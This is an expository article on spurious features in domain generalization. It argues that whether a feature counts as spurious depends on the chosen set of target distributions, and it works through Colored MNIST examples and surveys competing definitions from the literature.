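# Spurious features in domain generalization: why the label depends on the chosen set of target distributions

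## Domains, distribution shift and features that stop working

In supervised machine learning, a training algorithm uses many inputs with their correct labels to fit a predictor, a function that assigns labels to new inputs. The input might be a photograph and the label the animal in it, or the input might be a scan and the label a diagnosis. The method works well when the new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. When they come from elsewhere, the predictor can fail on cases that any person would find easy, because it relies on a property of the input that accompanied the label during training and no longer does. Researchers commonly call such a property a spurious feature, though they disagree about exactly what the term should mean.

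*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well on these pictures but fails on clear photographs of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to answer "cow" for green landscapes and "camel" for beige ones.

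Real systems show similar failures. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) adapted CLIP, a large model that links images with text, to pictures from camera traps (automatic wildlife cameras) in Africa. The adapted model identified 84.77% of animals correctly on the African pictures but only 16.17% on an American dataset. The two collections differ in species as well as in backgrounds and lighting, so the drop cannot be attributed to the background alone. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect better by generating pairs of scenes with and without a misleading element, such as an umbrella in a sunny street when the question is about the weather. They tested 15 vision-language models from early 2025 or before, and the best answered 51% of the misleading scenes correctly, against 82% of ordinary questions. Because they had kept only scenes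 that at least one of three leading models got wrong, their result shows that the failure exists in large, broadly trained models but not how common it is.

### Why training picks up the background

A feature is any property of the input that a predictor can compute and use. In a table of patient records, the columns are features. A network that takes pixels as input learns its own features, so it can respond to grass even if nobody has named grass as a feature.

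Training needs a measure of error. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a number, larger for worse mistakes; the simplest gives 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The risk of a predictor $f$ on a distribution $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate. The developer can't compute it exactly from a finite sample of $P$, so ordinary training minimizes the average loss on that sample. This procedure is commonly called empirical risk minimization, or ERM (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*).

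Minimizing average loss rewards the use of any feature that helps predict the label. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that an extra feature can never raise the lowest achievable risk, because a predictor can ignore it. If the feature carries information that the others lack, using it usually lowers the risk. For example, when a fence hides half of an animal, the grass in the background helps identify it. When the animal's shape and the background would each suffice alone, the average loss is the same whichever one the network uses, so the training criterion doesn't favor the shape.

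Arjovsky and colleagues also give an example small enough to work through by hand. The label $Y$ is now a number. One feature, $X_1$, is its cause; the other, $X_2$, is its effect:

- $X_1$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.
- $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus fresh noise, also with variance $\sigma^2$.
- $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise with variance 1.

Suppose half the training data come from a source with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and half from one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares fit to the pooled data puts a weight of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$. Its average squared error is about 0.94, compared with 15 for the best predictor that uses $X_1$ alone. Because ERM minimizes average loss, it relies almost entirely on $X_2$, which is nearly a copy of the value being predicted.

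### Several domains, none of them the target

The two sources in that example are domains. A domain is a setting that produces data, such as one hospital or one year. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a joint distribution over inputs and labels. Many papers use the term "environment" instead. The boundaries between domains are sometimes obvious, as with separate regions, but sometimes an analyst has to draw them, for instance by dividing one company's records into periods.

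Pooling data from different domains discards information about how they differ. In a hypothetical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, compared with 90% in another's. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass varies from place to place, but it is lost when the two collections are shuffled together. Such shuffling is standard practice. For example, the well-known MNIST set of handwritten digits was made by mixing samples that different writers produced under different conditions, so that the training and test portions would resemble each other.

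Domain generalization is the problem of learning from several training domains and then predicting well in a target domain from which the developer has no data. Domain adaptation is easier because the developer has some data from the target, typically inputs without labels. A company that fits its software to one hospital using that hospital's undiagnosed scans is doing adaptation. If it sells the same software to hospitals it has never dealt with, it faces domain generalization. According to Zhu and colleagues, adaptation seeks low risk on one fixed domain, while generalization seeks low risk on a new domain drawn at random. The distinction is slightly blurred because the earliest formulation of domain generalization, from 2011, allowed the predictor to use the new domain's unlabeled inputs at prediction time, though most later work does not.

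Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a method with no data from the target must assume that some statistical regularity holds in both the training domains and the target. Methods differ in which regularity they assume. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks under equal conditions, carefully tuned ERM did as well as the specialized algorithms. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine video, sound, text or vibration signals and found only marginal gains over ERM overall. The gain was larger in diagnosing motor faults, where the best specialized method reached 78.2% accuracy against 69.9% for ERM, but a model with access to the target's own data reached 99.9%. For recognizing people's activities from phone sensors, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*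 (2026) reports no alternative training objective that significantly beats ERM.

One explanation, from Zhu and colleagues, is that in the usual image benchmarks a single function of the picture is the best predictor in every domain, so a method that ignores domains can in principle do as well as one that uses them. They study problems where the best predictor changes with the domain, as when one annotator finds a sentence offensive and another does not. For these problems, they prove that pooled training does worse than a predictor could with some information about the domain.

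### What can change between domains

That contrast depends on which part of the joint distribution changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu et al., 2026) classifies the possible changes and illustrates them with medical examples.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner and its images look different, but any given image still implies the same diagnosis as before. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change. A disease may be more common in one region than in another, while sick patients' scans look alike in both. An ambiguous shadow is then more likely to mean disease where the disease is common, so a predictor's probabilities need correcting. Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. If doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the same image can receive a different label.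 Abdelsamea and colleagues add a case they call conditional shift, where the signs of a disease differ, as when tumors vary in appearance between populations.

Real shifts tend to combine different kinds of change. Duan and colleagues describe an American online retailer that trained a model to predict which new customers would make no repeat purchase over the following year. The training data covered customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company, which had never offered more than 20% off, launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, and it later applied the model to customers who arrived after the launch. These customers had a different profile, which is covariate shift. Large email discounts, previously associated with customers leaving, also became associated with customers staying. The probability that the neural network would rank a departing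 customer above a loyal one fell from 0.729 to 0.676, where 0.5 is chance.

A change in the relation between inputs and labels is also the hardest to notice. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, reports tests of a detector that monitors incoming inputs without their labels. Changing the label frequencies triggered the detector whenever it also shifted the inputs substantially. Scrambling which label went with which input ruined the model's accuracy but left the detector at its baseline. No detector that sees only inputs could do better, because the inputs had not changed.

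The cow on the beach is hard to place in this scheme because the kind of shift depends on how much of the input one considers. Duan and colleagues classify it as covariate shift, which is right for the photograph as a whole, since a cow on sand is still a cow and only the mix of pictures has changed. But if one considers only the background, its relation to the label has changed. This may be part of why *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) finds that changed relations are prevalent in tables and changed inputs in images. A photograph generally contains the animal, while a row in a table often leaves out something that influences the label. When that missing factor changes, the relation between the remaining columns and the label changes too.

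### Doing well on average and doing well in the worst case

"Predict well in a new domain" can mean two different things, and Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, write both as optimization problems. The average-case goal supposes that domains turn up with certain probabilities $\pi$ and asks for the lowest expected risk across them:

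$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi}\,[R_D(f)]$$

The worst-case goal takes a set of distributions, written $\mathcal{Q}$ here, and asks for the predictor whose highest risk anywhere in the set is as low as possible:

$$\min_f \; \max_{D\in\mathcal{Q}} \; R_D(f)$$

The training objective affects which features a predictor uses. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes how minimizing average error tends to make a predictor use every feature that is informative on average, whereas researchers focused on the worst case have sought predictors that use only features with a stable relation to the label. A predictor with low average error can still do very badly across a large group of domains, while one built for the worst case often gives up accuracy to guard against events that hardly ever happen. As a compromise, Eastwood and colleagues propose minimizing the level that a predictor's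 risk stays below in, for example, 90% of domains.

The worst-case goal is undefined until the set $\mathcal{Q}$ is specified. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contained every possible distribution, then for any predictor that gives a definite answer to each photograph, it would include a domain where the correct label is always the other animal. Every such predictor would therefore have a worst-case error rate of 100%, and the goal could not rank them. Collecting more training domains does not remove the difficulty, since any collection is finite and the maximum includes domains that nobody has observed. Eastwood and colleagues accordingly call the worst-case problem impossible to solve without restrictions on how domains may differ. The average-case goal also depends on an assumption, the probabilities $\pi$, but a small error in them usually does limited damage, whereas adding one distribution to $\mathcal{Q}$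 can change which predictor is best in the worst case.

In the cause-and-effect example, whether $X_2$ is a feature to use or to avoid depends on the set of target domains. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the way $X_1$ and $X_2$ arise, but keep the rule that $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of limited size. Their set therefore contains a domain in which $X_2$ is always one million, whatever the label. In that domain the pooled predictor, with its weight of 15/16 on $X_2$, has a squared error of roughly 880 billion, while the predictor that uses only $X_1$ does no worse than before. In a narrower set, $X_2$ always arises from $Y$ as it did in training, and only $\sigma^2$ varies, between 10 and 20. The pooled predictor's highest squared error is then 0.96, and that of the predictor using only $X_1$ is 20. The training data and the two predictors are the same in both cases.

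## Spurious relative to a set: the definition and a worked example

The feature $X_2$ in Arjovsky and colleagues' example was worth using for one set of target domains and ruinous for another, so a definition of "spurious" has to name the set. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $\mathcal{Q}$ the target set, the distributions on which the model has to work. The worst-case risk of a predictor $f$, and the minimax predictor, which has the lowest worst-case risk, are

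$$R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f) = \max_{D\in\mathcal{Q}} R_D(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{\mathcal{Q}} = \arg\min_f \; R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)$$

Let $f_P$ be the optimal predictor on the training distribution $P$, which ordinary training approximates when data are plentiful. For a feature $Z$, let $\mathcal{F}_{-Z}$ be the set of predictors whose output never depends on $Z$. Suppose that $Z$ helps on $P$, so that $f_P$ has lower risk there than any predictor in $\mathcal{F}_{-Z}$. There are then two reasonable definitions of "$Z$ is spurious relative to $\mathcal{Q}$."

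The reliance version compares the predictor that ordinary training produces with the best one that does without the feature. $Z$ is spurious if

$$R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f_P) > \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{-Z}} R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)$$

The exclusion version looks only at the minimax predictor. $Z$ is spurious if

$$f_{\mathcal{Q}} \in \mathcal{F}_{-Z}$$

The reliance version suits a developer who has an ordinarily trained model and could replace it with one that never receives $Z$. The exclusion version suits a developer who trains for the worst case from the start and wants to know whether $Z$ is useful.

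Exclusion is the stricter of the two. If the minimax predictor ignores $Z$, it is also the best predictor in $\mathcal{F}_{-Z}$. Unless another predictor ties with it, $f_P$ has a higher worst-case risk, because $f_P$ uses $Z$. The converse can fail because ordinary training may put so much weight on $Z$ that dropping it would lower the worst-case risk, but a smaller nonzero weight would lower it further.

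### Colored MNIST reduced to two bits

The Colored MNIST benchmark illustrates the difference. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from the MNIST digits by giving images of 0 to 4 one label and images of 5 to 9 the other, then flipping a random 25% of the labels. Even a classifier that identifies every digit correctly is therefore right only 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green to match its label, except for mismatches in 10% of the images in one training domain, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test domain. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, close to the 85% and 10% achieved by using color alone. A network trained and tested on grayscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

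Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, removed the images and kept two bits of input, one for the digit's shape and one for its color. In this stripped-down form the whole problem fits on a page:

- The label is one of two values, each equally likely.
- Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, in every domain.
- Color agrees with the label with probability $p$, which varies from domain to domain.
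- Given the label, shape and color are independent.

Let $p = 0.9$ in training. Each domain is specified by its value of $p$, and a target set is a range of these values. This example uses three ranges, 0.8 to 0.95, 0.6 to 0.95 and 0.1 to 0.95, all of which contain the training distribution.

### Accuracy has one threshold

The choice between following shape and following color matters only when the two disagree. In training, color is right and shape wrong in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases, while shape is right and color wrong in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. The optimal classifier therefore follows color, and its accuracy in any domain is $p$. The best classifier that ignores color follows shape and is right 75% of the time in every domain.

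Under the reliance version of the definition, color is spurious when the lowest $p$ in the set is below 0.75. If $p$ ranges from 0.8 to 0.95, the color classifier is right at least 80% of the time, which is above 75%. Its accuracy can fall to 60% if $p$ ranges from 0.6 to 0.95, and to 10% in the widest range.

The exclusion version requires the minimax predictor. A predictor is minimax if it is optimal on one distribution in the set and its risk is no higher on any other, because every rival has at least as much risk on that one distribution. At $p = 0.8$ the optimal classifier follows color, and it is more accurate at higher $p$, so it is minimax for the narrowest range. At $p = 0.6$ the optimal classifier follows shape, because shape is more reliable than color there. Its accuracy is the same in every domain, so it is minimax for both wider ranges. When performance is measured by accuracy,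 the two versions give the same answer, which changes at $p = 0.75$.

### Log loss has two

Many models output a probability for each label, and developers commonly train them with log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Because shape and color are independent given the label, their evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds. Code shape as $s$ and color as $c$, each +1 or −1 according to the label it points to. The optimal predictor in a domain with parameter $p$ is then

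$$\ln\frac{\Pr(Y=+1\mid s,c)}{\Pr(Y=-1\mid s,c)} = s\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} + c\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Shape always has weight ln 3 = 1.10. In training, color has weight ln 9 = 2.20.

To find the reliance threshold, take the trained predictor and work out its loss separately for images whose color agrees with the label and images whose color does not. When color agrees, the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 27/28 if shape agrees too and 3/4 if it doesn't. When color disagrees, the two probabilities are 1/4 and 1/28. Shape agrees three times in four, so the average losses are

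$$0.75\ln\tfrac{28}{27} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{4}{3} = 0.099 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.75\ln 4 + 0.25\ln 28 = 1.873$$

The risk in a domain with parameter $p$ is $0.099\,p + 1.873\,(1-p)$, which rises as $p$ falls. The best predictor that ignores color has a log loss of 0.562 in every domain. The two losses are equal at $p \approx 0.74$, so under the reliance version, color is spurious when the set extends below that value. The threshold for accuracy is nearly the same.

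The exclusion threshold is quite different. Any predictor's risk is linear in $p$, as it was for the trained one. If color has a positive weight, the risk decreases as $p$ rises, so the worst domain is the one with the lowest $p$. If that lowest $p$ is above 0.5, the predictor that is optimal there gives color a positive weight. It is therefore optimal for its own worst domain, and by the shortcut it is minimax. For the range 0.6 to 0.95, the minimax predictor gives color the weight ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

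At $p = 0.5$, color carries no information, so the optimal predictor there gives it no weight. That predictor's risk is 0.562 in every domain, so it is minimax if the range includes 0.5. For a range of values around the training domain, the minimax predictor ignores color exactly when the range contains 0.5. Under log loss, each domain here has only one optimal predictor, so there are no ties.

| Range of $p$ | Worst accuracy, following color | Worst accuracy, following shape | Worst log loss, trained predictor | Worst log loss, shape alone | Worst log loss, minimax | Minimax weight on color |
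|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 80% | 75% | 0.454 | 0.562 | 0.415 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 60% | 75% | 0.809 | 0.562 | 0.547 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 to 0.95 | 10% | 75% | 1.695 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |

The middle row is where the two versions part. The trained predictor is much worse than one that has never seen color, so on the reliance version color is spurious. Yet the minimax predictor still uses color, so on the exclusion version it is not. The same split occurs whenever the lowest $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.74. What a developer should do in that band is reduce the weight on color, not delete it. (In regression, a feature's weight can shrink gradually in much the same way as the allowed shift grows.)

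In the middle row, the developer should ignore color when the metric is accuracy but not when it is log loss, because color changes the minimax predictor's confidence without changing its decisions. Color's weight of 0.41 is too small to outweigh shape's 1.10, so every yes-or-no decision matches shape, and accuracy is 75% in every domain. The predictor's confidence is 82% when the two features agree and 67% when they disagree, whereas shape alone would always give 75%. Using color lowers log loss from 0.562 to 0.547 in the worst domain and from 0.562 to 0.456 at $p = 0.9$.

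Because risk is linear in $p$, only the ends of a range affect the worst case. A target set containing only $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$ therefore has the same minimax predictor as the full range between them, and that predictor does not use color even though the set does not contain $p = 0.5$. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves a more general result for families of distributions that differ in how the label relates to a nuisance, such as color. If the family contains a distribution where the label and the nuisance are independent, and certain other conditions hold, the optimal predictor for that distribution is minimax over the whole family.

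### Trained networks follow the pattern roughly

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, ran an experiment that is close to a test of this calculation. They trained networks on Colored MNIST with several methods, held out the domain where $p = 0.1$, and varied the training domains. One method was group DRO, which minimizes the highest loss across the training domains and so directly targets the minimax predictor for them.

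With training domains at $p = 0.9$ and 0.8, group DRO classified 26.0% of the held-out images correctly. Adding a domain at 0.7 raised this to 36.4%. Adding one at 0.2 instead, so that the training domains lay on both sides of 0.5, raised it to 71.4%, near the 75% that shape alone allows. ERM also improved with the domain at 0.2, but only to 52.6%. All these figures are somewhat inflated because Salaudeen and Koyejo chose the networks' settings using data from the held-out domain.

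The middle figure does not fit the calculation well. With training domains at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the minimax weight on color is 0.85, less than the weight on shape, so an ideal predictor would have scored 75%. The calculation treats shape and color as two bits that are equally easy to read, but a network has to learn shape from pixels, and color is probably much easier to learn.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in real text. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, they trained a language model to predict from Amazon reviews whether readers had found them helpful. They set separate cutoffs for "helpful" for positive and negative reviews to control how often sentiment matched the label. A match was a positive review labeled helpful or a negative one labeled unhelpful. Only 30% of the training reviews matched, so an ordinarily trained classifier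 learned to treat positive sentiment as a sign that a review was unhelpful. Its accuracy fell as the match rate rose, and it did worse than chance in a test domain where the rate was 80%. Models trained with a penalty on using sentiment did better in domains where the match rate was far from 30%, but were somewhat less accurate where it was close to 30%.

### What the verdict depends on

Four things can change whether a feature counts as spurious: the target set, the training distribution, the loss and the other features.

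The reliance version depends on the training distribution through $f_P$. If the developer had trained at $p = 0.6$ instead of 0.9, ordinary training under log loss would have given color a weight of 0.41, and the reliance threshold would be about 0.55 instead of 0.74. Relative to the range 0.6 to 0.95, color is therefore spurious for a developer who trained at 0.9 but harmless for one who trained at 0.6. The exclusion version does not change, because the minimax predictor depends only on the target set. In that version, $P$ matters only for the preliminary condition that the feature helps in training.

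The choice of loss matters even when two predictors make identical decisions. Kamath and colleagues give a case where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, while color agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The ERM predictor uses both features, but its decisions always follow shape, so color affects its confidence and not its accuracy. In a domain where color agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the ERM predictor's loss, measured as half the squared error, is 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a predictor that uses shape alone. Color is therefore spurious on the reliance version under this loss, but the question does not arise under accuracy, which is the same for both predictors in every domain.

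The other features determine how accurate a classifier can be without color. If shape agreed with the label 85% of the time, the training-optimal classifier would still follow color at $p = 0.9$. In the narrowest range, 0.8 to 0.95, its accuracy could fall to 80%, while a classifier that followed shape would stay at 85%. Color would then be spurious in this range, where it was not before. If there were no shape feature, a classifier that ignored color would have to guess. Color would be worth following even in the range 0.6 to 0.95, since 60% accuracy is better than 50%. So adding or improving one feature, such as with an extra column in a table or a better scanner, can make an existing feature spurious without changing how that feature behaves.

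Shape can also be spurious under this definition. Consider a target set in which color agrees with the label 90% of the time in every distribution, while shape's agreement ranges from 10% to 95%. This set contains the same training distribution as before. Under log loss, the trained predictor's worst-case risk is 0.550, while the risk of the predictor that uses only color never exceeds 0.325. Because shape's range includes 50%, the minimax predictor ignores shape. Shape is therefore spurious under both versions of the definition. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) uses such a reversal to prove that no predictor can work well on every set. It constructs two families of distributions over two binary features. In the first family, the only predictor that beats chance on every member is the one that copies the first feature. That predictor is always wrong on one member of the second family, so no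 predictor beats chance on every member of both families.

### Which papers name the set

Most papers that discuss spurious features rely on some set of target distributions, but only some say so in the definition. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it is not expected to hold in the future as it did in the past, so the label depends on a forecast. Their formal objective, however, is the worst-case risk over all possible experimental conditions, including hypothetical ones such as switching off the Sun. The expected conditions and all possible conditions are very different sets, and the color example shows how much the choice between them can matter. Kamath and colleagues write the same worst-case objective for an arbitrary set and then apply it to Colored MNIST with $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1.

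Veitch and colleagues are the most explicit. They write out the minimax predictor for a stated set, in which the causal relationships and the label frequencies stay fixed and only the non-causal association between the label and some attribute varies. They also say that whether a given dependence is spurious is a problem-specific judgment. Their theorem on the subject shows that a predictor unaffected by the attribute is not, in general, minimax. For example, when the task is to predict a review's helpfulness, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. A predictor whose output must not change with sentiment has to ignore this extra detail, even though the detail is useful in every domain of the set. The two predictors coincide under further conditions, mainly that the parts of the text that sentiment influences add nothing useful.

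Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, define spurious features relative to a set of distributions. They split the input into an invariant part and a spurious part. In every distribution of the set, the label depends on the invariant part in the same way, and the spurious part depends on the label alone. The distribution of the invariant part may vary between domains, and so may the relation between the label and the spurious part. For example, the share of smokers may differ between hospitals while the relation between smoking and lung cancer stays the same. A "spurious-free predictor" with respect to such a set depends only on the invariant part. Shape and color fit this form for every range of $p$, with color as the spurious part. This includes the range 0.8 to 0.95, where the spurious-free predictor is less accurate in every domain than one that follows color.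 Wong and colleagues' argument for ignoring the spurious part assumes that its relation to the label can change greatly, as that of $X_2$ did in the wider set. So the form of the set determines which features their definition calls spurious, but whether it is wise to avoid them depends on the set's size. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, make a similar point about causal predictors, which are optimal in the worst case when the class of shifts is rich enough but can do worse than other predictors when shifts are bounded.

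Salaudeen and Koyejo define invariance, the opposite of spuriousness, relative to a set of domains. They call a representation "domain-invariant" if it is invariant across particular observed domains, and "domain-general" if it is invariant across every domain that a given causal graph could generate. They acknowledge that their method discards information that may be stable in the domains a user expects. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that the difficulty of removing spurious correlations also depends on the set. It defines the "spurious complexity" of a set of environments as a measure of how many candidate representations look almost invariant across them. A set with little diversity can leave many such candidates.

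Other papers use a single distribution instead of a set. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) defines spurious correlations as those that hold in the source domain but not in the target domain. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) uses an ideal reference distribution, in which every combination of label and attribute is equally common. For shape and color, this is the domain $p = 0.5$, regardless of where the model will be deployed. Using this reference would mislead a developer who deploys only where $p$ is at least 0.8.

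The most precise single-distribution definition comes from work on algorithm selection, where a model predicts which of several optimization algorithms will do best on a given problem. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, and during deployment it carries none. They prove that relying on it then raises the squared error. Let $h$ be the predictor and $\bar h$ its average over the spurious feature for each value of the core feature. In deployment,

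$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2]$$

The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes. Whenever $h$ relies on that feature, the term is positive, so averaging the feature out helps.

For a target set with a single member, Tanaka and colleagues' definition amounts to the exclusion version under log loss. Color is then spurious only if $p$ is exactly 0.5 in deployment. In the test domain of Colored MNIST, where $p = 0.1$, color is not spurious by this definition, because reversed color predicts the label as well as color did in training. Color is spurious there under the reliance version, because the trained classifier's accuracy falls to 10%.

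Their experiment, however, uses a test that matches the reliance version. They trained two models to predict which of two algorithms would win on a problem, where both algorithms consider only the order of the problem's values, not their size. One model received all 59 summary features of each problem, and the other received only the 36 that depend on order or position. Tanaka and colleagues then stretched the values of the test problems without changing their order, so the right answers stayed the same. The share of variance explained by the full model fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while the restricted model's share stayed at 0.45. The full model is therefore the better choice when future problems resemble the original ones, but the restricted model is better when stretched values are expected. Tanaka and colleagues note that the removed features, taken together, do not meet their own definition,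 because those features also carry some information that survives the stretching.

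## How this definition differs from causal, statistical and human-judgement definitions

Many papers call a feature spurious without reference to any set of target distributions. In statistics, the word usually describes an association with no causal link behind it. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how far machine-learning researchers follow that usage. They searched Semantic Scholar for open-access papers that matched "spurious correlation," "spurious feature" or "shortcut" and had at least one citation, and found 713. They kept the 49 relevant papers from a random 200 and added 16 frequently cited papers from the bibliographies. Both researchers coded these 65 papers independently, then agreed on a codebook. They screened the other 513 papers with an assistant and applied the codebook to those that remained, bringing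 the sample to 287.

Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition. Bell and Wang found four other grounds for objecting to a correlation, which they call pragmatic frames. A paper could invoke several:

- Generalizability (126 papers, 44%): the correlation fails on unseen data.
- Relevance (104 papers, 36%): the correlation has no bearing on the task.
- Harmfulness (80 papers, 28%): using the correlation does social or ethical harm.
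- Human-likeness (53 papers, 18%): a person doing the same task would not use it.

The percentages depend on two readers' judgment and on the search terms, but the causal share is so small that it would remain small even with moderate coding errors. The set-relative definition belongs to the generalizability frame. Bell and Wang's main criticism of that frame is that researchers rarely specify which distributions a correlation should generalize to. In the set-relative definition, the target set specifies those distributions.

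### Definitions based on causes and correlations

The causal definition dates back at least to Simon (1954), who argued in *Spurious Correlation* that an analyst can't tell from two variables alone whether their correlation is genuine. The analyst has to add other variables and equations, along with assumptions about how they fit together. The correlation is genuine if the original two variables are causally related in this wider system. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, applies the idea as a statistical test. It counts an association between $X$ and $Y$ as spurious if the association is significant on its own but vanishes after conditioning on a suspected common cause $C$.

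Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, leave causation out. They argue that in language understanding every correlation between the label and a single word is spurious, so a word on its own should leave all labels equally likely. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader would not judge a film review by that word alone. Real datasets easily break this rule. Suppose that people collecting reviews discard a negative one containing "amazing" with probability $r$. Among the remaining reviews with that word, the positive share is

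$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

which is two thirds when $r = 0.5$. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't bring it back to one half.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, as Gardner and colleagues require, but a model could still memorize the word pairs and misread "not very good." If pairs are spurious too, so are triples and longer combinations, and balancing all of them leaves a dataset from which no model can learn anything.

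The same four phrases show how much this view differs from the causal one. "Good" alone carries no information about the label, yet changing "good" to "bad" always reverses it. Conversely, if the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, though replacing it with "movie" would usually leave the sentiment unchanged. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a small grammar of such sentences to prove that a word can be uninformative even though the label depends on it, or informative even though the label does not depend on it. He recommends concentrating on words of the second kind, partly because their relationship to the label is more likely to change in a plausible target distribution. Reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

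Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide the causal idea into necessity and sufficiency. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature would produce the label in an example that lacks both:

$$\mathrm{PS}(x_i,y) = \Pr\big(Y(X_i{=}x_i)=y \;\big|\; X_i\neq x_i,\; Y\neq y\big)$$

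Here $Y(X_i{=}x_i)$ is the label the example would have had with the feature set to $x_i$, and the probability is an average over contexts. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1-\mathrm{PS}$, so it depends only on sufficiency. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, and they call such features irrelevant. Removing the word "not" often changes the label, but adding it doesn't reliably produce any particular one, so "not" is necessary but still spurious. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), by contrast, a feature is spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it, so "not" would not be spurious. Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, because context can alter the effect of almost any feature in language. They suggest treating features with high sufficiency as non-spurious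 in practice.

### Definitions based on ideal data and human judgment

Another group of definitions compares the training data with a distribution in which the suspect link is missing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) assumes that an attribute depends on the label in training and is independent of it in testing. The ideal distribution in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, where every combination of label and attribute is equally common, leads to a definition in terms of information. Let $T$ be the most compact summary of the input that keeps everything useful for predicting the label under the ideal distribution. A learned representation $T'$ contains spurious features if $T$ does not fully determine it:

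$$H_{\text{ideal}}(T' \mid T) > 0$$

The entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about $T'$ once $T$ is known. For example, "Don't worry" and "Be calm" mean nearly the same thing, but only the first contains a negation, so a sentence's meaning does not determine whether it contains one.

The same paper recommends a target set that contains the ideal distribution. In the shape-and-color example with log loss, following that advice guarantees that color is spurious under the exclusion version, because any range of $p$ that includes 0.5 makes it so.

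Relevance definitions depend on what someone wants the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting pictures into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds, both in nature and in the dataset, but the background is still spurious if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the task is to classify them by habitat, the background becomes relevant and the bird's features become spurious. A photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures is spurious for a different reason, because the correlation comes from how the pictures were collected.

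Human judgment also enters through the people who inspect a trained model. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, define three degrees for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs:

- A correlated feature often appears with a class but does not imply it, as a bird feeder often appears with a hummingbird.
- It becomes spurious when the classifier treats it as a feature of that class.
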